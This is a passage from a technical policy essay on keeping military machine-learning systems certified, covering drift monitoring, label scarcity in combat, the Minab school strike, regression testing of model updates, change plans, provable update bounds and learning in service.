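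The convoy drone makes about 200 observations on a trip, counting each pass over a vehicle as one. If both monitors' delays carried over to this setting, the new monitor would raise an alarm about a quarter of the way through the trip, and the older one would do so only after the convoy had arrived.

Prinster and colleagues tested the main monitor in *WATCH* on records of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, with a 1% limit on false alarms. It detected changes after about 115 to 190 observations, while methods that track the model's errors directly took roughly 475 to 810. The main monitor needs the correct answer for every observation. A second monitor uses only the inputs, and comparing the two helps to diagnose the cause of an alarm. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers has probably changed. If both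 do, the inputs have moved too far from the reference data for the main monitor to adjust.

Some monitors guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms, which is weaker than limiting the chance of ever having one. In *WATCH*, accepting a false alarm about every 20,000 observations shortened the delays only modestly, to between 102 and 156. A fleet of 200 drones that each fly 500 hours a year and pass 600 vehicles an hour could then have 3,000 false alarms a year. Under the stricter guarantee, at most about two of the 200 drones would ever raise one.

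A flight can easily break assumptions behind both guarantees. Liu and colleagues assume that, before any change, the scores are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference data. But a road through a wood can produce fifty shaded vehicles in a row, and the score may climb even though the operating domain includes woodland. Mixing observations from several drones on different roads would help. The mathematics also needs checking. Prinster and colleagues later found that their theory had omitted a necessary assumption. They corrected the theory, and their experimental results did not change.

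### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm about the images does not show how many errors the recogniser is making. Counting them requires labels (the true class of each vehicle), so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images.

The crudest way to estimate a model's accuracy is to use its average confidence. This would have failed for the Air Force program described earlier, which was 90% confident but right only about 25% of the time. A better method sets a threshold using old labelled images. If the model was right on 96% of them, engineers choose the confidence level that it exceeded on 96% of them. If it exceeds that level on only 88% of the new images, its estimated accuracy is 88%.

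*ALSA* (2025) compares several such methods on image benchmarks. Estimates based on average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 4.8 to 9.5 percentage points, and those from the threshold method by 1.3 to 4.6. One of the paper's own methods was off by only 0.6 points on one benchmark but by 7.3 on another. The convoy drone may miss at most 1% of tanks, so even an estimate that is typically off by 1.3 points cannot show whether the drone still meets that limit.

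Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) puts these estimated errors into a sequential test and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for their inaccuracy. It reports good control of false alarms on real data under several kinds of shift. But the second model also learned from old data, so an unfamiliar camouflage pattern could mislead both.

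*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee of detecting when a model deteriorates, but only under assumptions about how the data change. It also criticises earlier monitors for needing the training data after deployment. This requirement is a serious problem for a military drone, because an enemy who shoots it down could recover classified images from that data.

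### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the question

Any method that estimates a model's accuracy from unlabelled data needs assumptions about how the data has shifted, and better algorithms will not remove that need. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that accuracy cannot be estimated without such assumptions, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with two different error rates.

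Suppose a simple recogniser labels a vehicle "tank" whenever it detects a gun barrel, and no civilian vehicle appears to have one. The approval test covers 300 vehicles, including 150 tanks. The barrel is visible on 120 of the tanks, so the recogniser misses the other 30, an error rate of 10%.

Later the drone passes another 300 vehicles, and only 60 images show a barrel, half as many as before. Two explanations fit equally well:

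| | Label shift: fewer tanks | Covariate shift: fewer visible barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 75 | 100 |
| Barrel visible | 60 | 60 |
| Barrel hidden, so missed | 15 | 40 |
| Error rate | 5% | 13% |

With label shift, tanks look as they did before, so the barrel is still visible on four out of five, and the error rate has halved. With covariate shift, a given kind of image is as likely as before to show a tank, so one in six vehicles without a visible barrel is still a tank, and the error rate has risen by a third. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so the team can tell which shift has happened only from other information, for example that the enemy has just withdrawn a tank battalion.

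Concept shift can be impossible to detect from a model's inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if cats and dogs swapped names overnight, nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. The same is true when the enemy starts moving troops in commercial lorries. The lorries look as they always did, so a monitor that examines only images cannot detect the change.

Monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four data sets, on subjects such as hospital readmissions and credit defaults, in which the inputs changed but accuracy did not fall materially. All five standard detectors tested could easily distinguish the new data from the old. However, the paper's threshold for a material fall was about 4.8 percentage points, so some changes it calls benign would be unacceptable for the convoy drone.

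### Why labels are scarce in combat

In a trial, the testers know which vehicles are tanks because they placed them there. In combat, a vehicle's identity is harder to confirm because the vehicle drives away or burns on ground that the enemy holds. An analyst can label the image later, but must work from the same picture that may have caused the recogniser's error.

Soldiers usually investigate what the drone reported, so the labels that do arrive show whether its alerts were right, but much less about the tanks it missed. If analysts could confirm 20 vehicles a week, a monitor that needed 190 labelled observations would take more than nine weeks to raise an alarm, and a campaign may be over by then.

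Teams can make better use of scarce labels by choosing which images to label. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical study of shift detection, suggests training a classifier to tell new images from old ones, then asking people to label those it most confidently identifies as new. If the recogniser is wrong on many of these, the shift is probably harmful. The error rate on these images does not measure the overall error rate, because the team deliberately picked unusual ones.

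An army can also create labels by sending its own tanks along the road. Thirty independent passes have a 96% chance of including at least one miss if the miss rate has risen to 10%. But the army's own tanks may look quite different from the enemy's.

### What JSP 936 requires

Paragraph 179 of the British directive requires teams to monitor the operational environment at a "contextually appropriate rate", to ensure that the system stays within its operating domain. Paragraph 180 separately requires them to monitor the AI's performance at "an appropriate rate". MOD also recommends that a subject matter expert check the AI's output where it supports important or risky decisions. The team's plans should describe how the team will monitor performance throughout the system's life and report the results.

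The duties need different evidence. A team can monitor the environment with weather reports, flight logs and unlabelled images, but monitoring performance requires labels or an estimate that depends on assumptions. Monitoring only the environment is not enough, because the woodland that tripled the recogniser's error rate was inside the operating domain, and so are the lorries carrying troops.

CSIS objects that the "appropriate rate" has not yet become a concrete contractual term. The vague wording is defensible in a directive that covers everything from payroll software to weapons, because one rate would hardly suit them all. In a contract, however, a supplier cannot price the work needed to meet an "appropriate" rate, and an army cannot easily show that the supplier has breached the requirement.

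A team could decide how often to check for drift based on the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose the army sends out 50 convoys a week, one of which has a tank ahead, and drift raises the miss rate from 1% to 13%. If the team notices after a month, about 0.6 convoys on average will have driven towards a tank without warning. If it notices after a day, the figure is about 0.02. This difference favours daily checks, but the drones meet only one tank a week, too few to measure the miss rate daily. The team can check the images every day, but it can measure performance only through staged tests or after a long wait.

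A contract could require the supplier's monitor to detect a listed change, such as snow that lowers the detection rate from 99% to 95%, within 200 vehicles in nine trials out of ten. It could also allow at most one false alarm per drone per year. An independent team could test at least the detection requirement before delivery. CSIS makes a related proposal to use results from the AI Model Arena, MOD's pilot facility for testing models, as the baseline for monitoring in service. Departures from that baseline would trigger a new evaluation.

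### Evidence from fielded systems

CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, as its surroundings change and adversaries adapt. To document this in a fielded system, someone would have to measure the same frozen model's performance at two dates, using labelled operational data. Armies seldom have such labels, and they have good reasons not to publish results from which an enemy would learn when a system works badly.

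The figures given earlier for Maven, the American program for finding objects in imagery, show how much a change of season could matter. But they compare conditions, not dates, so they do not show a model declining in service. The Patriot air-defence system faced many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles in 2003, which makes it a fielded example of the class-frequency problem, but it had no learned component.

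### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Most of the evidence so far points to an old record rather than a drifted model as the cause, although people have described the strike as a failure of AI.

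The site's history is the best-established part. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated them at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website.

American responsibility is well supported, but the government had not formally accepted it. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one American missile had struck the school. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), military leaders had for months held off ordering a standard intelligence review that would help explain what happened.

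The claim that the intelligence was out of date comes mainly from unnamed officials. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said that US Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst's missed note and systems that did not share information. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), also relaying American reports, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

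The role of AI is much less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It also reported that the language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, still wrote only that an algorithm "reportedly" identified the target.

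Accounts of the warnings are also hard to reconcile. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, and that Palantir, which makes the system, denied responsibility for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform did have alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they refer to different people or different software.

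An investigator can distinguish a stale record from a drifted model by rerunning the same model with a current record. If the answer becomes correct, the outdated record caused the error. If the model still gets it wrong, the model may have drifted, or it may never have worked on such cases. At Minab, the reported error was an entry that had been accurate while the building belonged to the base. This resembles concept shift, since the correct label for the same coordinates had changed, but retraining a model would not have corrected the entry. A drift monitor would probably have missed the error because the entry itself had not changed.

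Ordinary software can guard against stale records by checking dates. It could block any proposed target if nobody had confirmed what it was used for from an image taken in the last 90 days. If CNN's sources are right, a warning is not enough, and only a named officer should be able to lift the block.

Even a recent image can be misread, so armies also need to find out what they hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools are making things better or worse unless they assess the effects of the operations that use them. These assessments would also supply some of the labels that monitoring in combat lacks.

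## Updates: when a changed model can keep its approval

An army that finds its recogniser drifting will usually want to retrain it. But an authority certifies one configuration for one use, so on a strict reading the certificate lapses when any parameter changes. Requiring a complete new approval for every update may leave the fleet flying for months with a model known to be out of date, but if no update needs one, the drones will soon carry a different model from the one approved.

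The simplest policy is to avoid updates. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed within a defined operating domain. This suits a first certificate, but the model will soon need updating if the enemy keeps introducing new tanks. Someone then has to decide how much of the old evidence applies to the new model. They can do this before the new model flies if people release each version, but not if the model changes its own parameters in operation.

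### What makes a changed model the same system

Checking whether two models' files are identical is both too strict and too lenient a test of whether the models are the same, though a computer can do it in a second. Changing one parameter out of millions produces a different file, even if the change may never alter a label. The same file can also produce different labels on a different processor.

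Retraining is meant to change some of a model's answers, so no useful update can pass a test that counts two models as the same only if they give the same answers.

The US Department of Defense instead compares a modified autonomous weapon with what officials approved. Under its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones and so "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

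For the armed drone, adding a new class of target could clearly require a new review. A retrained recogniser is a harder case. Retraining changes the parameters that turn an image into a label, but not the layout of the network or the training program. It therefore changes the "algorithms" only if that word means the trained model rather than the program. On that reading, every retraining changes them, and someone has to judge whether the difference is substantial. The programme that wants the update will usually judge first. A stricter text would set a measurable threshold, for example by requiring a new review whenever the error rate for any type of vehicle exceeds the approved limit.

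### Retraining, fine-tuning, replacement and new hardware

Full retraining builds a new model from the old and new images together. The requirements, the old images and the training program carry over, but the old test results apply only to the previous model.

Fine-tuning starts from the approved parameters and continues training, typically on a small set of new images. Its effects can spread well beyond the subject of the new data. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned language models for narrow purposes such as answering medical or legal questions, and only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed fell within the intended scope.

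When a supplier replaces its model, the army still has its own requirements and test images but may know little about the new model. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops. Before anyone reuses a model, including a retrained one, the person responsible for the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, dependencies and known errors. The ministry also advises considering access to data and algorithms, as well as to the finished model, when writing contracts. Such terms will matter more if replacements become routine, as they may if the Pentagon meets its aim of using new commercial models within 30 days of release. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the army may not notice a replacement unless it sends the same test images every day and compares the answers.

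Moving a model to new hardware doesn't change its parameters, but processors round numbers differently. The ministry requires teams to analyse and mitigate the differences between the two systems, and to demonstrate continued performance after a substantive change such as a new processor or operating system.

A lemma in Usama and Qadir's paper helps limit this work. If a change alters no score by more than δ, it can alter the label only where the two highest scores were within 2δ of each other, because the top score may fall by δ while the second rises by δ. For example, if the new processor shifts no score by more than 0.01, only images whose two highest scores differ by 0.02 or less can get a new label. If 150 of 10,000 test images meet that condition, the team can concentrate on those, but it must still justify the 0.01 limit for images outside the test. A new camera is a larger change,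 because it alters every image before the model receives it.

### When a better average hides new errors

Developers usually justify an update by its better average. Suppose they test the old and new recognisers on the same 10,000 passes. The old one labels 9,500 correctly and the new one 9,600, but 200 passes that used to be correct are now wrong:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
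|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update corrected 300 errors and introduced 200. Researchers call the new errors negative flips. Comparing accuracy before and after the update shows only the net reduction of 100 errors, which would be the same if the update had corrected 100 and introduced none.

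The seriousness of the 200 new errors depends on which types of vehicle they affect. Suppose the test contains 20 types with 500 passes over each, and the old model labels 475 passes correctly for each type. If the new errors and the corrections are spread evenly, every type loses 10 correct labels and gains 15, and few people would object to the update.

If all 200 new errors are on one type, such as buses, the new model keeps only 275 of the 475 correct labels for buses. Even if it corrects all 25 of the old model's errors on buses, it is right on 300 of 500, so accuracy for buses falls from 95% to 60% or less. An armed drone that may mistake a bus for a tank cannot keep its approval after such a drop. The army could reject the update or retrain the model with more pictures of buses. It could also exclude roads with buses from the approved use, but that restriction would be very hard to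 follow.

Errors can cause problems even when they are spread evenly, because operators learn which labels they can trust. A crew that has never known the drone to mislabel an ambulance will probably stop checking ambulances. The new model may be better on average but make errors in cases the crew no longer checks.

Real updates can have this pattern. One of Usama and Qadir's medical updates raised a language model's accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers to those questions switched between right and wrong. So about 4.4% of the answers became right and 3.3% became wrong.

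### Why new training can erase old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, is the extreme case. It happens because the model uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, and training lowers the penalty only on the images it receives.

A recogniser with a single parameter is enough to show the mechanism. It calculates one number for each vehicle and chooses "tank" if that number is above a threshold:

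| | Tanks | Lorries | Threshold halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Under trees | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A model trained on images of open ground has a detection threshold of 6 and misses every tank under trees. Developers therefore train it on woodland images, which lowers the threshold to 3. The model now finds the tanks under trees, but it also labels every lorry in the open a tank. A threshold of 4.5 would have worked in both places, but training moved past it because none of the woodland images penalised a lower threshold.

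*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedies for forgetting. Developers can mix old images into the new training data, which is called replay. In the example, replay would bring the threshold to about 4.5. Developers can also add a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to the old task, or allow training to change only some of the parameters. These remedies often reduce forgetting, but none guarantees that the old ability survives, so the team still has to test for it.

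### What regression tests have to show

Paragraph 172 of the British directive, JSP 936, requires that checks on updated AI include "testing for both existing and new behaviours", and names regression testing as a method. Paragraph 181 requires teams that intend to modify their AI to have procedures to ensure "the continued assurance of acceptable behaviour" and to manage changes in risk.

Directive 3000.09 requires the American armed services to test "any changes to the system following IOT&E" (initial operational test and evaluation, the first formal trial in realistic use). They must also monitor each weapon to identify "when changes to the system design or operational environment require additional T&E". Including the environment is useful because a move into woodland can then require new tests even if the model has not changed. The directive's 2012 edition called for a software regression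 test to confirm that changes had not degraded critical safety features.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so these provisions would not cover the drone that warns convoys, even though soldiers may die if an update makes it miss tanks.

In conventional software, a single failed regression test normally blocks the release until someone explains it. A learned component will nearly always fail a few, and neither directive specifies how many new errors are acceptable. The team should set limits before it sees the results, probably one for each type of vehicle. It could also list cases where performance must never get worse, such as clearly marked ambulances in daylight.

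The test set needs enough passes of each type to reveal new errors. In the bus example, 42% of the formerly correct passes over buses became wrong, so testing ten such passes would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. If only 5% had become wrong, the team would need to test about 60 passes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one new error.

Comparing two models can also reduce the labelling needed. If both give an image the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the image adds nothing to the difference between their error counts. On 10,000 unlabelled images like those in the table, the models would disagree on between 500 and 700, depending on how often they make different mistakes on the same image. Analysts could label only those images and learn exactly how many errors the update had corrected and introduced, though they would learn nothing about the errors that the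 two models share.

### A change plan approved in advance

If an authority can predict what will change, it can approve the method of updating along with the first model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. It lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, the procedure for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new application for each. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment, though it does not cover military systems.

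A plan for the convoy drone might look like this:

| Subject | Content of the plan |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New parameters, from retraining on new images of the approved region |
| Changes that need a new approval | Different vehicle types, camera, network layout or use of the labels |
| Tests | The original limits for every type of vehicle, on images the developers have never seen |
| Release | Two drones carry the new model for a week before the rest of the fleet gets it |
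| Withdrawal | The fleet returns to the previous model within a day if a limit is breached |

Under the plan, the authority judges the tests rather than the model, which makes errors in the tests more serious. Suppose one candidate model in five is unacceptable, and the test wrongly passes 5% of those. The army then installs an unacceptable model about once in 100 updates. With one update a year this hardly matters, but with weekly updates it would happen about every two years.

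Small losses can also accumulate. If the plan compares each model only with its predecessor and allows the detection rate to fall by 0.2 percentage points each time, ten updates can lower the rate from 99% to 97% and triple the number of missed tanks. The plan should therefore also compare every new version with the first approved one.

A harder problem is that a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. An army cannot predict which decoys its enemy will invent, whereas a medical device manufacturer often knows which scanner hospitals will buy next year. A plan that permits "any change needed to counter new threats" is too broad for the authority to assess. Change plans therefore suit seasonal retraining better than the urgent updates for which armies most want faster approval.

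### A proved region of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose settling part of the question by proof before the update exists. Engineers calculate a region around the approved parameters in which every model keeps a stated property. Any update whose final parameters fall inside the region therefore keeps the property, whatever data or training method produced it.

For example, the small network that steers the drone back to its route sets the bank angle to a × A − b × B, where a and b are both 0.1 in the approved version. The drone must never bank by more than 12 degrees. The angle is greatest either at 100 metres from the route, where it equals 100a, or at 200 metres, where it equals 200a − 100b. If a stays between 0 and 0.105 and b is at least 0.09, these angles cannot exceed 10.5 and 12 degrees respectively, so any a and b within those ranges keep the drone within its limit.

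Retraining might now produce an update that leaves a at 0.1 and reduces b to 0.07, which would make the drone bank by as much as 13 degrees. The update procedure moves b to the nearest permitted value, 0.09, which reduces the greatest angle to 11 degrees. Mathematicians call this step projection. It takes little computation because it only compares each parameter with its two limits.

For a real network, the engineers use interval propagation, as they do to prove a property over a range of inputs, but here the parameters vary instead. Each calculation takes at most four times as long as an ordinary run of the model. A program widens the parameter intervals as far as it can while keeping the guaranteed accuracy on the old task above the required minimum.

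The widest region was not the most useful, because the program tended to let parameters that hardly affected the output vary more while holding the important ones almost fixed. The researchers therefore saved several regions from earlier in the calculation and chose among them when the new data arrived.

In one experiment, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time. Across 100 runs, its accuracy was competitive with that of established methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training. Finding the region took 13 of the 43 seconds. The researchers also applied the method to a larger image classifier and to language models that detect hate speech, but updated only the last part of each model.

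Protecting the old task can prevent the model from learning the new one. In the hardest version of the digit test, a network restricted to an ordinary region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% on average when the researchers used a little data from the second task to decide which parameters to free. An army could do the same only if it already had some pictures from the place where it was about to deploy.

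The bounds also become looser in deeper networks, so the early layers can barely change. This suits an update that adds a new combination of familiar shapes, but probably not one for a new camera, which would require changes to the early layers.

For the convoy drone, the main weakness is that the experiments protect only average accuracy on the old task. A region that guarantees 95% overall could contain a model that mislabels every bus. The method would let the team calculate a separate region for each type of vehicle and accept only updates inside all of them, but each added region leaves less room for learning.

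The guarantee also depends on sample size, because the method subtracts a margin from the measured accuracy to account for the finite set of images. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.2 for 10,000. To guarantee a miss rate below 1% with this margin, the team would need about 15,000 independent images of tanks, even if no model in the region missed any of them. The zero-failure bound would reduce this to 300, but only if the images had not been used to choose the region.

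Even a perfect result would satisfy only half of paragraph 172, because the proof concerns existing behaviour. The team must still test whether the updated model has learned anything useful.

### A declared envelope of change

Usama and Qadir restrict the inputs on which a model may change instead of restricting its parameters. Before training, the developer declares a set of inputs, called the envelope, on which decisions may change. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change the envelope afterwards to fit the results. After training, the team runs the original and updated models on the same incoming data. Every decision that changes outside the envelope counts as leakage.

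If the drone's developers retrain its model for woodland, the envelope might be "vehicles under trees". If this covers 2,000 of 10,000 images, and the new model changes 420 labels inside the envelope and 80 outside it, the leakage is 80 / 8,000, or 1%. A limit on the total number of changes would not work, because even with no leakage this update would change 4.2% of all labels. The developers must also report the size of the envelope, since an envelope that contained every image would always have zero leakage.

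The team can count changes without knowing what the vehicles really are, so it can use ordinary images from operations. The statistical test resembles the running scores that detect drift. The team may check the result at any time and stop when it is good enough, but this flexibility requires more images. To show with 95% confidence that leakage is below 5%, a test of fixed length needs about 60 images without a change, whereas the paper's general formula requires about 160.

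The experiments used 34,136 questions from 11 subject areas and language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary updates leaked far too much. The usual remedies, including replay and smaller training steps, either left too much leakage from rule-like updates or removed much of the intended change.

Anchoring worked better. In this method, developers also train the new model during the update to repeat the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions like those it will receive in use. This cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of fine-tuning. The anchored models were then certified as having at most 5% leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand questions, and the certificates could be combined over four successive updates. On one of the two main models, anchoring removed part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

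The method could not certify any update to a model used for open-ended conversation, because grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even when the model was unchanged. A vehicle recogniser is a more promising candidate because it chooses from a fixed list of labels, but the experiments did not include one.

A 5% limit on leakage is too loose for the convoy drone, whose miss rate must stay within 1%. Outside the envelope, the new model can miss a tank only if the old model also missed it or if the decision changed. The new miss rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the rate of changed decisions, which is the leakage. If the old rate really is 0.6%, leakage of 5% allows a new rate of up to 5.6%. Leakage would have to stay below 0.4%, and the team would need at least 750 passes without a changed decision to show this.

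Those passes must also be over tanks. If one vehicle in 100 is a tank, leakage of 1% over all traffic could mean that the new model has changed its decision on every tank. The team therefore needs images that it knows show tanks, which largely removes the advantage of working without labels. The certificate is still useful as a warning, because a high leakage figure shows early that an update has affected far more than its developers intended.

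### Redoing only part of a safety case

Engineers can also reduce the work by recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that when something changes, they redo only the affected evidence. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a related idea, the dynamic safety case, which uses monitoring data from operations to help show which parts of the safety argument have weakened.

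The convoy drone's safety case had five supporting claims. Four kinds of change would affect them as follows:

| Claim | Retraining for woodland | Supplier's new model | New processor | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning within the limits is safe to rely on | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The images represent the operating domain | Extend | Redo | Keep | Redo |
| The developers chose a suitable model | Redo | Redo | Keep | Check |
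| The model meets both limits on new images | Redo | Redo | Keep | Redo |
| The model works equally well on the drone | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |

The savings are large for a new processor and small for retraining. If programmers change the drone's return-home function, they can often show that the map display does not use it and keep the display's test results. A neural network has no such separate parts. Any parameter may influence any label, so retraining can change any test result, and the team can keep an old result only if it has a reason to think the result still holds. A proved region or a low leakage figure could provide that reason, so the three approaches work better together.

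The links are also only as good as the engineers' knowledge of the system. Suppose the supplier's new model is more accurate but takes twice as long to process an image. The drone now gets five images on each pass instead of ten, and still needs three "tank" labels to send a warning. If the model labels 70% of tank images correctly, and the images are independent, the chance of a warning falls from 99.8% to 84%. An engineer who linked the claim about limits to the model's accuracy, but not to its speed, would miss this drop. A few tests of the whole system after every update, including parts that should not have changed, take little effort and help protect against missing links.

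### Project AMMO

The US Navy uses uncrewed underwater vehicles to look for mines. A learned model examines the sonar images and distinguishes explosives from objects such as fish traps. A model that works over sand may do badly over rock or debris, so the Navy needs to update it often. In 2022 the Navy began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

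Five companies received agreements to build the tools, which were software for retraining models, tracking versions, monitoring performance and sending updates to the vehicles. Three other organisations, Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the recognisers, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.

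Part of the delay came from the Navy's practice of tying software updates to hardware maintenance, not from machine learning. A new model had to wait until crews took the vehicle out of the water. Under AMMO, the Navy can send the model by remote link when the vehicle surfaces.

In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Edwards reports that the time needed for an update fell by 97%. Verdict, citing DIU, says it fell from six months to a few days. A Marine officer who led the project told Bloomberg in 2024 that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week. Domino, one of the five companies, adds in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining itself went from 12 months to six days. Official sources support the six-month figure for deployment, but the 12-month figure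 for retraining is the company's own.

DIU's Navy lead told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions needed 10 fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These benefits come from using a recogniser at all, so they do not show that rapidly updated models were as reliable as the ones they replaced.

The published accounts contain much less information about testing. Fiddler AI, another of the companies, reports that its product passed three phases of government acceptance testing, which covered its functions, security and automated installation. These tests assessed the company's software, which monitors images for drift and helps developers investigate the model's decisions, rather than the model itself. None of the accounts includes a retrained model's detection rate, its false-alarm rate or the number of mines it missed that the previous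 version had found. The Navy may well have measured all of these and kept the results secret.

Sailors review the images the vehicles send back. Like the drone operator's check, their review catches false alarms more readily than missed mines, and examining every image in which the model found nothing would use up much of the time the model saves.

The five companies moved from prototypes to production in 2024. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that Domino received a further $16.5 million in April 2025 and that the project began to expand beyond mine-hunting. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports that a year later, with Iranian mines threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that vehicles trained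 on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

Such a move would change both the targets and the seabed. Retraining the model for Hormuz could also cause forgetting, so that it no longer recognised the Russian mines. The Navy could keep a separate frozen model for each region and reinstall the Baltic version when the vehicles return. Each version would need its own evidence, and crews would need a reliable way to confirm which one a vehicle was carrying.

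A week is also short for testing. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300 passes over practice mines without a miss, or six days if a vehicle can make 50 independent passes a day. Replaying old sonar recordings takes only hours and can reveal forgetting, but recordings from the Baltic are poor evidence of how well the system would detect mines on the seabed at Hormuz. Using several vehicles at once would shorten the trial if the Navy had enough realistic copies of the new mines.

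## Learning in service: systems that change themselves

In Project AMMO, people decided when each new model entered service. A system that learns in service changes its own parameters, perhaps many times a second, without anyone approving each change. The best reason to allow this is that some problems arise too suddenly for developers to send an update. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of a B-1A bomber that crashed in 1984. Its wings had changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft too unstable for its control system. A controller that could relearn how the aircraft responded might have saved it.

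### Memory, adaptive control and updates

A system can change its behaviour without learning. If the convoy drone stores a tank's position on its map and warns the next convoy an hour later, it is using memory. The stored data have changed, but the recogniser has the same parameters and would give the same image the same label. Clearing the map restores the system that the authority examined.

Aircraft have long used gain scheduling, a conventional form of adaptive control. A control surface has more effect at high speed, so the autopilot moves it less. Engineers calculate the right strength of response, or gain, for each speed beforehand and store the results in a table. In their report for the FAA, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) do not count this as adaptive, because the aircraft only looks up values that engineers have already analysed. A truly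 adaptive controller measures how well the aircraft is responding and adjusts its own gains, so it is learning in service even if it adjusts only a few numbers.

Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that no commercial aircraft used learning algorithms of this kind, and blamed the certification process. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues still found none in civil aviation, although missile guidance had used adaptive systems effectively.

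Learning in service differs from an update in who decides to install the new model. If a drone trains a model overnight and waits for an engineer to approve it, the result is an update, even though the training took place on the drone. If the drone installs the model without that approval, it is learning in service.

### The argument against certification

The argument is that a certificate covers a known configuration and lapses at the first change, because learning in service produces configurations that nobody has examined.

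Wilkinson and colleagues explain why the configurations are so hard to examine. A parameter can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range, so no review or test programme can check them all. A tester also may not know what output to expect, because the right answer depends on what the system has learned so far.

The premise about known configurations is weaker than it looks, because a certificate can cover ordinary software containing numbers that change in flight. To hold its course in a crosswind, for example, a conventional autopilot adds up its past errors, and the total differs on every flight. Engineers have not examined every possible total, but they have examined the rule that calculates it and the limits on its effect.

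The premise that the configurations are unexamined is true in the sense that nobody has examined them one at a time. But a proof can cover infinitely many at once, as it did for the permitted parameter ranges of the small steering network. A tester can also check that the bank angle stays below 12 degrees without knowing the network's exact state. Both methods work because engineers could write the requirement as a number. Nobody can write down which images show a bus, so the premise is close to true for the vehicle recogniser.

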